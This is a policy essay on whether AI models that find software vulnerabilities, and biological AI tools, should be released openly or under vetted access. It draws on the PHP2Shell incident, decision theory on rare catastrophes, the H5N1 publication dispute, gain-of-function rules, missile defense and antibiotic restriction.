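On Friday, October 16, one of the original researchers told Chainguard, a company that supplies secured software, that something was coming in PHP. According to Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, whose account is reproduced in *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026), his team found the flaw on its own that night by giving a leading AI model little more than an instruction to look for serious flaws in PHP. Knowing where to look was apparently all they needed, and an attacker with a similar model might have done as well with the same hint.

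A day later, somebody tried to exploit the flaws on a decoy server that Amazon runs to observe attackers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaws.

The embargo broke on October 20, when the flaws' official identification numbers spread on forums and social media. A consultant who had posted them later apologized, and Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* quotes the consultant's explanation that a contact had said there was no embargo. The maintainers brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on October 21. Calif then mistakenly published a video of a working attack, and copies circulated after it took the video down. Chainguard published software containing the fix at 07:41 UTC on October 21, more than six hours before the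 scheduled release. The PHP Foundation, which pays for much of the language's development, objected that attackers could now study the fix while most users could not install it. Lorenc apologized for the added stress but defended the decision, which he said he had made after talking to other researchers.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, counted thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the official announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and eventually millions. London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia went offline as a precaution.

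Most of these attempts seem to have failed. A researcher quoted in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) attributes this to a common protection that shuffles where a program's code sits in memory, and says much of the circulating attack code did not work on real systems. The first confirmed success came within days, again against decoy servers, according to Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí*. From October 30, attackers used the flaws against Check Point security equipment and installed backdoors and destructive tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

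About three weeks after the release, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and some experts interviewed for it thought people had overrated the threat. But break-ins are often discovered late, and the count may be low partly because many sites shut down or updated overnight.

The case gives a rough idea of how long repairs take. The fix was released 71 days after Calif reported a working attack to the maintainers. On November 19, another 29 days later, more than half of some 50 million exposed servers still lacked the fix, according to figures from the scanning company Censys in Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026). Outside scans can overcount or undercount unrepaired servers, because version numbers don't always show whether a server has the fix. But if the count is roughly right, fixing a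 single urgent flaw on even half the servers took more than 100 days, despite warnings from governments around the world. That is most of the four months at the short end of AISI's estimate.

### Would a head start go to waste?

The PHP maintainers had two years after the first signs in 2024, but they used them badly and made a repair only in response to a working attack. This supports critics who say that defenders won't act until the danger is real, and that restricting access only delays when they start.

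However, Calif got the repair written by demonstrating the danger to the maintainers in private, without everyone having to be able to build the attack. Public danger made many operators act quickly, but about half of the servers were still unrepaired after four weeks. Pressure from attackers is a harmful and unreliable way to get people to update.

The maintainers had too few people. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* reports that the PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors. From July on, the maintainers had to sort through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. According to the same article, nearly 73 percent of PHP installations run versions without official support. A head start that gives maintainers a better model but no money for reviewers could add to their backlog of reports.

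A restriction also hinders the defenders it leaves out, and they may be the ones who would have acted. Mowshowitz quotes the Internet Archive's founder, Brewster Kahle, as saying that on the night of the PHP release the Archive used Claude to write fixes for its old PHP versions and tested them on its own machines with simulated attacks by AI models. The Archive could not have done this overnight if it had had to wait for admission to a vetting program.

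Fixing flaws can create danger, because a published fix can reveal the flaw to attackers. Imagine a company that installs every fix a month late. It is fairly safe from 1,000 flaws in its software that nobody knows about. If vetted maintainers find and fix all 1,000, the company is exposed to each for a month, and attackers with a capable model could exploit many of them within a day. Defenders' work during the head start therefore raises this company's risk before lowering it, and raises it further if open models catch up while the fixes are coming out. Vetted defenders can reduce the danger by helping slow organizations install the fixes, or by publishing the most revealing fixes only when an update is ready.

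A head start can be useful even if each new model reveals flaws that the last one missed, provided that defenders keep getting each model first and fix most of one batch of flaws before the next arrives. This answers another objection, that the work never ends. Suppose a new model appears every four months, reveals another 1,000 flaws, and reaches attackers four months after defenders. Attackers can then find only the unrepaired flaws from batches that are at least four months old. If defenders repair half of the remaining flaws every two months, 250 are left from the latest such batch, about 63 from the one before, and so on, and the total levels off at 333. If repairing half takes twelve months, the total levels off at almost 3,850.

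The stock would shrink further if later AI models found fewer flaws, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, where a program contains a fixed number of flaws and defenders eventually find them all. PHP offers weak evidence of such a decline. In November its maintainers fixed 18 more flaws, seven of them critical, including one that a security company had found with AI. All of them required unusual settings or setups, as one would expect if researchers had already found the easiest targets. But this is one month in one project, and programmers keep adding code that may contain new flaws.

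Xiao and colleagues think that reducing the number of flaws is a more durable remedy. Programmers can rewrite critical components in languages such as Rust, which prevent many memory errors, and manufacturers can build in protections that block whole classes of attack. But rewriting old software is slow, and it doesn't help equipment that nobody will ever update.

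## Can rare or unevenly borne harms outweigh a favorable average?

A technology that prevents far more harm than it enables can still leave equipment exposed if nobody will ever update it. The same total harm can come from one enormous loss or a thousand small ones, and the victims may not be among the people who benefit. The total is also an estimate, and the developer may learn that it was wrong only after an irreversible release.

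### A small chance of an enormous loss

Suppose two technologies each prevent 100 units of harm. The first is certain to cause 40 units. The second has a 99 percent chance of causing none and a 1 percent chance of causing 4,000. If we weight each possible outcome by its probability, both technologies have an expected harm of 40 units and an expected net benefit of 60, so by this measure they are equally defense-dominant.

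Treating the two technologies alike makes sense for someone who faces many small, unrelated risks. A regulator who decides thousands of such cases will end up with a total close to the sum of their expected values, and one who accepts a lower expected value each time to avoid risk will probably end up with more harm. Expected-value reasoning also takes disasters into account. Broome (2013), in *A Small Chance of Disaster*, points out that a small chance of disaster may be the most important consideration in a decision, depending on how bad the disaster would be. If the rare loss were 40,000 instead of 4,000, the second technology would have an expected value of −300. Some apparent disputes about risk may therefore be about the size of the loss. Losing every hospital in a region at once, for instance, is worse than losing the same number over fifty years, because no neighboring hospital can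 take the patients.

The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks people may reasonably treat the two technologies differently even when they agree on every probability and on how bad each result would be. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, imagines a student who values success as a musician ten times as much as success as a lawyer, but has a 10 percent chance of the first and a 99 percent chance of the second. The expected values are almost equal, at 1 for music and 0.99 for law. Some people would want to make sure their life doesn't go badly and others would want a chance at something wonderful, and Buchak sees no argument that either group is wrong.

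Her theory represents this attitude with a third quantity, alongside probability and value. The worst result of the second technology is −3,900, with a 0.99 chance of doing 4,000 better, so its expected value is −3,900 + 0.99 × 4,000, or 60. A risk-avoidant person gives the improvement less weight than its probability. If the weight is the square of the probability, one of Buchak's examples, the result is −3,900 + 0.9801 × 4,000, or 20.4. This is the average from playing the gamble twice and keeping only the worse result. If the weight is the cube of the probability, the value falls to about −19, so at that weighting it would be better if nobody had the technology.

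Risk aversion also affects the comparison with vetting. Suppose the earlier scheme, with coverage of 0.8, leakage of 0.3 and a running cost of 5, cuts the chance of the catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.3 percent.

| Policy | Certain harm of 40 under open access | 1 percent chance of 4,000, by expected value | 1 percent chance of 4,000, with squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | 60 | 60 | 20 |
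| Vetted access | 63 | 63 | 51 |

With squared weights, coverage could fall to about 0.49 before open access became better, instead of 0.77.

Buchak argues that when we choose for other people and don't know their attitudes to risk, we should give bad outcomes as much weight as a reasonable person could. A developer who publishes or withholds a model chooses for millions of people who have never said what risks they would accept. Withholding it, for example, could leave patients exposed to attacks on hospitals that wider access might have prevented. If open access made a catastrophe less likely, because more organizations could prepare for it, the same weighting would favor openness. Buchak offers her theory, which can account for the risks of both choices, as an alternative to the strong Precautionary Principle. That principle requires serious preventive measures whenever serious harm can't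 be ruled out, so it gives no guidance when the precautions carry such risks too.

Other philosophers reject Buchak's theory. Richard Pettigrew objects that it produces worse estimates. For a bet that pays 100 if a coin lands heads and nothing otherwise, expected value gives 50 and Buchak's squared weights give 25. Over a full set of such bets, the expected-value estimates have a smaller total squared error however the coin lands. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak replies that this fault in the estimates doesn't lead anyone to choose an act that is worse whatever happens. Rachael Briggs objects that the theory makes decisions harder to simplify, because part of a plan no longer has a stable value of its own. For a regulator, the value of one release might then depend on every other risk society is taking. Buchak accepts that her theory has some drawbacks but argues that its followers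 can still simplify their decisions in natural ways.

In *Risk aversion and the long run*, Thoma (2019) argues that, on common assumptions, rational people judge whole courses of action, and that Buchak's theory then recommends roughly the same choices as expected utility theory. If society took the second gamble 100 times independently, applying squared weights to the whole series would give each gamble a value of about 39 instead of 20. With 10,000 gambles, the value would be about 58. This is a good objection to risk aversion about ordinary software tools, which developers release constantly. It is weaker for a danger that society faces only a few times, or one that could destroy society before the results average out.

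### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). He hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, someone will eventually draw a black ball, a set of capabilities that makes the devastation of civilization extremely likely under the present world order. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than 50 percent that lasts over a decade.

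States today can't reliably stop every individual or small group from causing harm, and they have no dependable way to solve global problems together. A few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. The more damage a weapon does in one use, the harder it can be to make and still endanger civilization. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build a single small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five could make a pathogen that kills billions from one release, Bostrom expects civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

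A technology could prevent millions of ordinary crimes and still be a black ball. The leakage calculation for vetting assumes that harm falls in proportion to the misuse prevented. But Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent, since the remaining half would often be enough. By the same reasoning, a vetting scheme that stops half of all attackers may do little against a weapon that needs only one attacker. Bostrom is more hopeful about the first few years of a technology that still requires specialized equipment, when closer screening of the people who work in the relevant laboratories could reduce the risk and allow time for other defenses.

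Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He thinks the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. He isn't relying on risk aversion in Buchak's sense, so someone who maximizes expected value could agree. His argument counts against a favorable average mainly because an average based on past incidents includes no event of the size he describes.

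The Overcoming Bias blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that nobody has produced data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs or computer hacking. It also warns that "bad cases make bad law", so policies designed for extreme scenarios may turn out badly. The lack of data is weak evidence about a weapon nobody has had yet. The warning about extreme cases is harder to answer, because one can imagine a disaster for almost any technology, and the result depends on a probability nobody can measure. With squared weights, for example, the second technology is worth 92 if the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 percent, 20 if it is 1 percent and −58 if it is 2 percent.

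Preventing a rare catastrophe can also carry extreme risks. Bostrom thinks that stopping a weapon anyone could make would require states to watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anybody who starts preparing an attack. He acknowledges that such surveillance could help despots stay in power, and he does not judge overall whether states should build it. A 1 percent chance that it leads to permanent tyranny should matter to anyone who counts a 1 percent chance of a pandemic against open access.

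The fear of a black ball is most concrete in biology, but even there the probability is unknown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, reviews the evidence. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. In one recent study, AI systems without safeguards gave people substantially more help than the internet alone on harmless tasks that resemble steps toward a biological weapon. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, but they were small and used weaker models. An attacker would still have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures. Legal limits also make it hard to run realistic experiments on the risk.

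Many specialized biological AI tools are already open. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite rated 23 percent of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5 percent of those were fully open source. Another found that only 3 percent of 375 tools had any safeguards. The same kinds of tools can help researchers develop drugs and vaccines, so restricting them would also lead to deaths if it delayed treatments. The evidence doesn't show that open biological AI would cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't rule one out either.

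### Who gains and who loses

Even if a technology is certain to cause 40 units of harm, it may distribute that harm unfairly. Suppose 100 well-staffed companies each avoid one unit of harm while four water utilities suffer ten units each. The net benefit is the same +60 as before, but the utilities' customers may get none of the benefit.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues in section 3.2.3 that attackers have the advantage against such utilities because repairs come late. Elsewhere, the paper describes how someone who took control of digital thermostats could switch them on and off every few minutes, and the resulting power surges could burn out transformers that take years to replace. It also describes how tampered sensor readings at a treatment plant could let contaminants into the public water supply. In both cases, many of the victims would be households that had no say in which software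 the operator used.

Giving these operators the same AI tools as everyone else may not help them. Bengio and colleagues note that AI tools have no standard methods of quality assurance, which makes them difficult to adopt in critical sectors that depend on reliability. Attackers can tolerate unreliable tools because a failed attack usually does them little harm. A hospital that tests a tool for a year before using it on patient equipment may be acting responsibly and still fall further behind attackers.

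The argument about infrastructure establishes that some defenders are likely to lose, but not that the world as a whole would, because section 3.2.3 contains no estimate of how many vulnerable plants attackers can reach or how often they would try to attack them.

Whether a gain for 100 companies can justify a loss for four utilities depends partly on whether it is right to add up benefits and harms across people. Utilitarians think it is. On their view, each unit of harm matters equally whoever suffers it, and refusing to release the technology would mean accepting 100 units of harm to prevent 40. T. M. Scanlon disagrees in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He holds that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that someone could reasonably reject. Objections to a principle must rest on what it would do to individuals, so many small benefits to different people don't combine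 into one large objection. In his best-known example, a worker at a television station is trapped under equipment and receiving painful electric shocks, and freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks the station must free him, however many people are watching.

If open access saved each of a million people a few minutes of inconvenience and left one town without safe water, Scanlon's view would count heavily against it. But a patient whose hospital could have used an open tool to prevent an attack has as strong a complaint against restriction as a patient whose hospital is attacked because the tool was open has against open access. When the individual losses are equally severe, Scanlon lets the number of people on each side break the tie. Whether his view favors restriction therefore depends partly on whether the 100 units of benefit consist of small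 savings or of people saved from serious harm.

The people at risk may also benefit. A water utility's customers use web browsers and banks, and they may gain more there than they can expect to lose from an attack on the utility. If, before the release, everyone could expect to gain overall, some of Scanlon's followers would say that nobody has a good objection to it. Others would look at the people who are actually harmed, since having expected to gain does little for someone who has drunk contaminated water.

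Compensation could repair some of this unfairness. The companies could pay the utilities 40 units and still be 60 ahead. Economists sometimes approve of a policy because the winners could compensate the losers, but that doesn't help the utilities unless they are paid. Money can replace stolen funds or damaged equipment, but it can't compensate someone who dies. It may also be impossible to show that a particular attack depended on a particular release. Bengio and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much AI has contributed even to cyberattacks in general. A compensation fund would be easier to run if it covered any serious attack on eligible utilities, whatever tool the attacker used.

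Paying for protection in advance is usually better. Suppose that spending 15 units on engineers, new controllers and isolating old equipment from the internet would halve the utilities' losses, from 40 units to 20. The total would then rise from 60 to 65. Such work can take years, so funding it only after the release would leave the utilities exposed in the meantime. Restriction without such funding isn't much fairer, because the utilities would face the same attacks once open models caught up.

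### Opening now or waiting to learn

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 0.7 chance that opening a model would be worth +60 and a 0.3 chance that it would be worth −100. Opening it now has an expected value of

0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 100 = 12.

Now suppose the developer can first find out which case is true, and that the delay costs 10 in the good case. It then opens the model only if the news is good, which gives

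0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 0 = 35.

Waiting gives up 7 on average but avoids an expected loss of 30, so it is better by 23, even for a risk-neutral developer. This result depends on the decision being irreversible, because a developer who could withdraw the model after bad news would have less reason to wait.

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) developed this idea for land that people can develop later but can't restore once they do. It showed that the chance to learn adds to the value of leaving the land alone. The OECD defines this added value, called quasi-option value, as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

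Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. For a new technology, some information may come only from use. If the developer learned nothing by waiting and opened the model later anyway, waiting would be worth 5, less than opening at once. But if the tests never reject a good model, waiting is better as long as they detect more than about 23 percent of bad ones. Vetted access can supply some of this information, and it also reduces the loss from waiting because some defenders already have the model.

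Waiting can be the worse choice when delay does lasting damage. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. While a developer waits, a hostile state might use its own tools to plant hidden access in power grids, which defenders with the model would have prevented. In the example, opening the model now is better than waiting if the delay causes a loss of more than about 43 in the good case. Waiting also loses much of its value if another developer is about to publish an equivalent model, because the harm in the bad case will happen anyway.

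In an extreme example, Bostrom imagines that Manhattan Project scientists had calculated a 1 percent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, and that ten more years of study would have settled the question. Waiting would have been immensely valuable, but the project's leaders feared that Germany would build the bomb first, and Bostrom thinks they might have gone ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the physicist Arthur Compton actually set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and that the calculated risk was lower.

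Like the specialists mentioned earlier, Bengio and colleagues are unsure whether AI benefits cyber attackers or defenders more, and they think the answer depends partly on decisions about access, research funding and standards. They wrote before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so their account of AI's cyberattack capabilities is out of date, but even with stronger models, it is still unclear which side benefits more. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Here, waiting leaves access unchanged, and possibly open. Restrictions can also be hard to reverse, especially once companies profit from them, although a government can at least repeal a rule.

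### How large an advantage is enough?

A ratio of benefit to harm can't settle the matter alone, but the examples show how much the required ratio can rise. With squared weights, a rare loss counts for about twice its expected size, so a technology has to prevent about twice as much harm as it is expected to cause before open access is better than nobody having it. By expected value, open access is better than the vetting scheme in the table once the benefit exceeds 115, about three times the expected harm of 40. With squared weights, the benefit has to exceed about 253, more than six times the expected harm.

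A larger benefit doesn't always weaken the case for waiting. If delay reduces the benefit by a fixed 10 units, waiting remains better by 23 units however large the benefit is in the good case. If delay instead reduces the benefit by a sixth, opening access immediately is better once the benefit in the good case exceeds about 257 units. As for fairness, a larger surplus makes it easier to protect the utilities, but they don't benefit from it until someone funds that protection.

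A modest defensive advantage is enough to justify unrestricted access to a password manager, because its worst misuse is limited and most people who might suffer from it can also use it. If a model would give a single group a real chance of killing a large part of humanity with a pandemic, preventing any number of burglaries or data thefts would not justify unrestricted access, though a better chance of preventing such a pandemic might. Models that find software flaws fall somewhere between, and the advantage they need depends heavily on what an attacker could do to a hospital or water plant before it replaces its old equipment.

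## How have other fields handled access to protective technologies?

Biologists faced questions about access long before AI developers did, because stopping the next pandemic may require studying how a virus could cause one. Governments have also restricted things that seem purely protective, including missile shields, antibiotics, bulletproof vests and strong encryption, each for a different reason. The encryption rules left weaknesses that still endangered ordinary internet users fifteen years after the US government relaxed the rules.

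### Reviewing dangerous research in advance

The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) points out that a method for weakening a virus to make a vaccine can also have offensive uses. The report considered it futile to restrict physical access to dangerous pathogens and biotechnology the way governments restrict nuclear material, because equipment and expertise had already spread around the world and scientists were publishing in more than 10,000 life-science journals. It acknowledged that rules for American researchers alone would have little effect, and it called for an international forum to encourage similar measures elsewhere.

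The committee focused on experiments rather than materials. It wanted researchers to get approval before carrying out seven kinds of "experiments of concern," including making an infectious agent more lethal and making a vaccine useless. Approval would come from the local committees that already supervised genetic engineering at some 400 American institutions. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*, the report also proposed a national advisory board and left decisions about publication to scientists.

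Once a study has produced a dangerous result, researchers and the journal can publish it in full, remove the details needed to repeat it, share those details only with people who need them, or not publish at all. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) describes a 2005 study of how a small amount of botulinum toxin at one dairy plant could kill 400,000 people. The Department of Health and Human Services asked the journal not to publish the study. The journal published it anyway, arguing that the public should know about the danger and that open inquiry ultimately makes people safer. According to Holtcamp, many biosecurity experts want to settle these questions before the research begins because a finished manuscript is almost impossible to contain.

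In March 2012 the US government adopted a policy on "dual-use research of concern". It listed 15 pathogens and toxins and seven effects, such as making an agent spread more easily. If a federally funded project involved a listed agent and one of the effects, officials had to assess its risks and benefits and agree on a plan to reduce the risks. If no plan was good enough, they could ask for redaction, classify the research or withdraw funding.

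Scientists worried that such reviews would take too much time and money. Two surveys suggest that few projects need them. In one, reviewers screened 3,444 progress reports from 2009 and flagged 2.9 percent as possibly dual-use. In the other, reviewers flagged 1.6 percent of 734 research registrations as potentially of concern, but on closer inspection found nothing that anyone could readily use to harm the public. The surveys don't show how long a review takes, or how many researchers would avoid useful projects to escape review.

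### The H5N1 papers

The 2012 policy came too late for the research that did most to shape American rules. The avian influenza virus H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Health officials feared it would mutate into a form that did (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). Two teams with US government funding, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, a common model for humans in influenza research.

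The work had a defensive purpose. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, its potential benefits included better treatments and vaccines, and monitoring bird populations for dangerous mutations. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* recounts that Fouchier presented his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and described the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". He had submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka had sent his to *Nature*.

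Both papers went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government and has no legal power over journals. In December 2011 all 23 members voted to recommend that the journals remove key details. In a statement quoted in *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, the board said the potential harm of full publication exceeded its benefits. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, the board's chair clarified that people with a legitimate need should still get the details.

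The researchers and journals agreed, but *Science* insisted that the government first provide a written plan for giving the details to every responsible scientist who asked. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in research that made H5N1 more transmissible among mammals. The pause lasted a year.

In February the World Health Organization held a meeting in Geneva, where 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The US government then asked its board to review revised manuscripts with more detail on how easily the viruses spread. In March the board reversed its position. It voted unanimously to publish one paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the other. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

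The board now thought the research less dangerous than it had first seemed. Another reason, board member Ken Berns told Holtcamp, was that no good international mechanism existed for sending the details to the people who needed them, and no agency was willing to set one up. Managed access had looked like the best policy in December, but in practice the board had to choose between telling everyone and withholding the details from most of the influenza researchers who could use them.

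It is unclear which decision was right. No known attack has used the papers, but we would expect that even if publication had slightly raised a very small risk. The case does show that a redaction plan needs someone to run it, and that the board should have asked who that would be before its first vote.

### From weighing benefits to prohibiting research

The dispute led the Department of Health and Human Services to adopt stricter rules for H5N1 in 2013. The first of the seven mandatory criteria, which Epstein regards as the most important, required that any virus a project would create could also evolve naturally. Otherwise, the research would protect people only against a disease that the researchers themselves might release. Another criterion required that no safer method could answer the same question.

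In 2014, after US government laboratories reported several accidents with dangerous agents, the White House paused funding for some research that makes influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. One group of scientists wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic viruses until someone had objectively measured the risks and benefits. Another group, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such research is essential and can be done safely, and that its benefits are hard to predict because its results are often unexpected. Guidance issued in 2017 and a policy issued in 2024 kept the principle that the benefits must justify the risk, but Epstein criticizes the 2024 policy for dropping the requirement that the virus be one that could arise naturally.

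That policy never took effect as planned. On May 5, 2025, the day before it was due to start, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. In the order, published by the White House as *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), Trump blames the Biden administration for insufficient oversight of "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a biological agent more harmful. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, officials had 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. They missed the deadline, Reason (2025) reported that September.

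The United States Government (2026) completed the replacement on July 20, 2026. It covers research with federal funding as follows.

| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Prohibited |
| Research that could potentially become dangerous gain-of-function research | Allowed only after an independent body recommends it |
| Research abroad that involves a country, institution or person of concern | Prohibited |
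| Other risky research in countries with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after an assessment of the threat and of the institution |
| Purely computational research | Allowed, unless it involves an entity of concern |

The definition of dangerous gain-of-function research lists seven outcomes that closely resemble the seven effects in the 2012 policy. Those effects led to a review if the project used one of 15 listed agents. The outcomes now lead to a ban for any biological agent, provided the research could have "significant negative societal consequences". According to a footnote, officials should weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures against those consequences, so they consider benefits when deciding whether a project is dangerous, but not after they have decided that it is.

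In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson welcomes the ban on dangerous gain-of-function research and says it covers experiments like those on H5N1. The American Society for Microbiology disagrees, warning in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the ban's broad categories will make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. The society's chief strategy officer would rather pay for safer facilities and training.

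Nobody can yet say who is right, because agencies had until mid-November 2026 to publish the detailed rules. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps projects already flagged as potentially dangerous paused until those rules and the independent review body exist. If the review body is slow, many projects that the policy would allow may be banned in practice. The policy doesn't cover privately funded research, although it strongly encourages other laboratories to adopt similar checks.

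### Managed access to biological AI

The exemption for computational research leaves most decisions about biological AI to its developers. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that an interagency group will monitor the field, but that the policy doesn't ban the use of AI in hazardous projects. The rules apply once a project plans to make a computer-designed organism. The 2025 order also told officials to revise the rules for screening synthetic DNA orders, another point at which a design becomes physical. According to a *Science* report listed by Homeland Security Newswire, the US has since imposed new rules on such orders, to "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts.

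In April 2026, OpenAI announced a model for biology and drug discovery in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) and offered it only to selected business customers, an approach the H5N1 board couldn't put into practice. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), customers had to be working to improve human health, conduct legitimate research and maintain strong security. That September, OpenAI opened the program to eligible organizations worldwide.

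Companies that develop drugs can pay for a life sciences AI model, but a team building a warning system for a poor region may not be able to. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI says it will sponsor access for trusted developers of defensive tools and help them launch their products. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* mentions early warning systems, diagnostics and vaccine development, and says some government partners also get access. The program pays for defenders who would otherwise go without, and does so without lowering the standard for admission.

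A developer can run such a scheme more easily than a government could have distributed the H5N1 details. Anybody who received those details could have copied them, whereas GPT-Rosalind's users send requests to a service that OpenAI can close. But OpenAI has financial reasons to favor the scheme, and its plan in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* describes only intentions. Nobody outside the company has measured how many useful defenders the scheme turns away. The scheme also can't do much about the many specialized biological tools that anyone can already download. More than 100 scientists have proposed acting earlier by tightening control over the sensitive biological data that developers use to train such models.

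### Missile defense

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which each promised not to defend its whole territory against long-range missiles. Each country could protect two sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The treaty also barred them from transferring missile defense systems to other countries.

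An interceptor favors defense in that it is designed to stop a weapon on its way to a city. In 1967, the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed limiting interceptors because he was worried about deterrence. The proposal baffled the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who thought defense was moral and offense immoral.

Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 900 of the other's. The victim could still fire 100, which is enough to ruin the attacker, so neither attacks. Then one country builds a shield that can stop 90 warheads. If it suffers a full surprise attack, 910 still get through. But if it attacks first, only 10 of its enemy's remaining 100 get through. The shield therefore helps its owner much more if the owner attacks first, even if it was built purely for protection. This gives the other country a reason to build more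 warheads, or to fire early in a crisis before it loses the ones it has.

The treaty kept both countries' missile defenses very small. The United States opened its only site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and shut it down within months, while the Soviet Union kept one around Moscow. Offensive arsenals continued to grow because both countries put several warheads on each missile. The treaty's supporters think it later made large reductions possible, since neither side needed extra warheads to overwhelm the other's defenses.

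Critics of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defenses, thought it immoral to leave citizens undefended deliberately. By 2001 they could also argue that the treaty was outdated because the Soviet Union no longer existed. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from it in 2002, saying that it stopped the country from defending itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states. Russia objected, but that same spring it agreed to cut its deployed strategic warheads by more than half. Critics of the treaty took this as a sign that the fear of an arms race was exaggerated. Defenders of the treaty point to 2018, when Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal, although he may have wanted them anyway.

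This reason for restriction applies to rivals who deter each other with threats, not to a hospital and the gang extorting money from it, so it is a weak reason to restrict most defensive software. It could matter between states if one became confident that its networks would survive retaliation.

### Antibiotics

Antibiotics don't help human attackers, and by almost any measure they prevent far more harm than they cause. Doctors restrict them because using them makes them less effective over time. In a large population of bacteria, a few may carry a mutation that lets them survive the drug. Treatment kills their competitors, so the survivors multiply, and they can pass the resistance gene to other bacteria, including other species. A person who takes penicillin for a cold, which it can't cure, therefore gains nothing and makes the drug slightly less useful to everyone else.

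Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that people who could buy it in shops might take too little and breed resistant microbes. Britain made penicillin prescription-only in 1947, and most countries now require a prescription for antibiotics, though many enforce the rule poorly. The World Health Organization sorts antibiotics into groups named Access, Watch and Reserve, and advises doctors to use the Reserve group only for infections that nothing else will cure.

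Restricting antibiotics has reduced resistance in some cases but not in others. After Finnish doctors cut back on erythromycin and related drugs in the early 1990s, Seppälä and colleagues (1997) found that resistance in a common throat bacterium fell from 16.5 percent to 8.6 percent in four years. In Britain, prescriptions of sulphonamides, another group of antibiotics, fell by about 98 percent during the 1990s. But Enne and colleagues (2001) found that resistance to them in the gut bacterium *E. coli* had not fallen, probably in part because the genes for it are passed on together with genes for resistance to drugs still in use. Restricting an antibiotic may work much better before resistance spreads than after.

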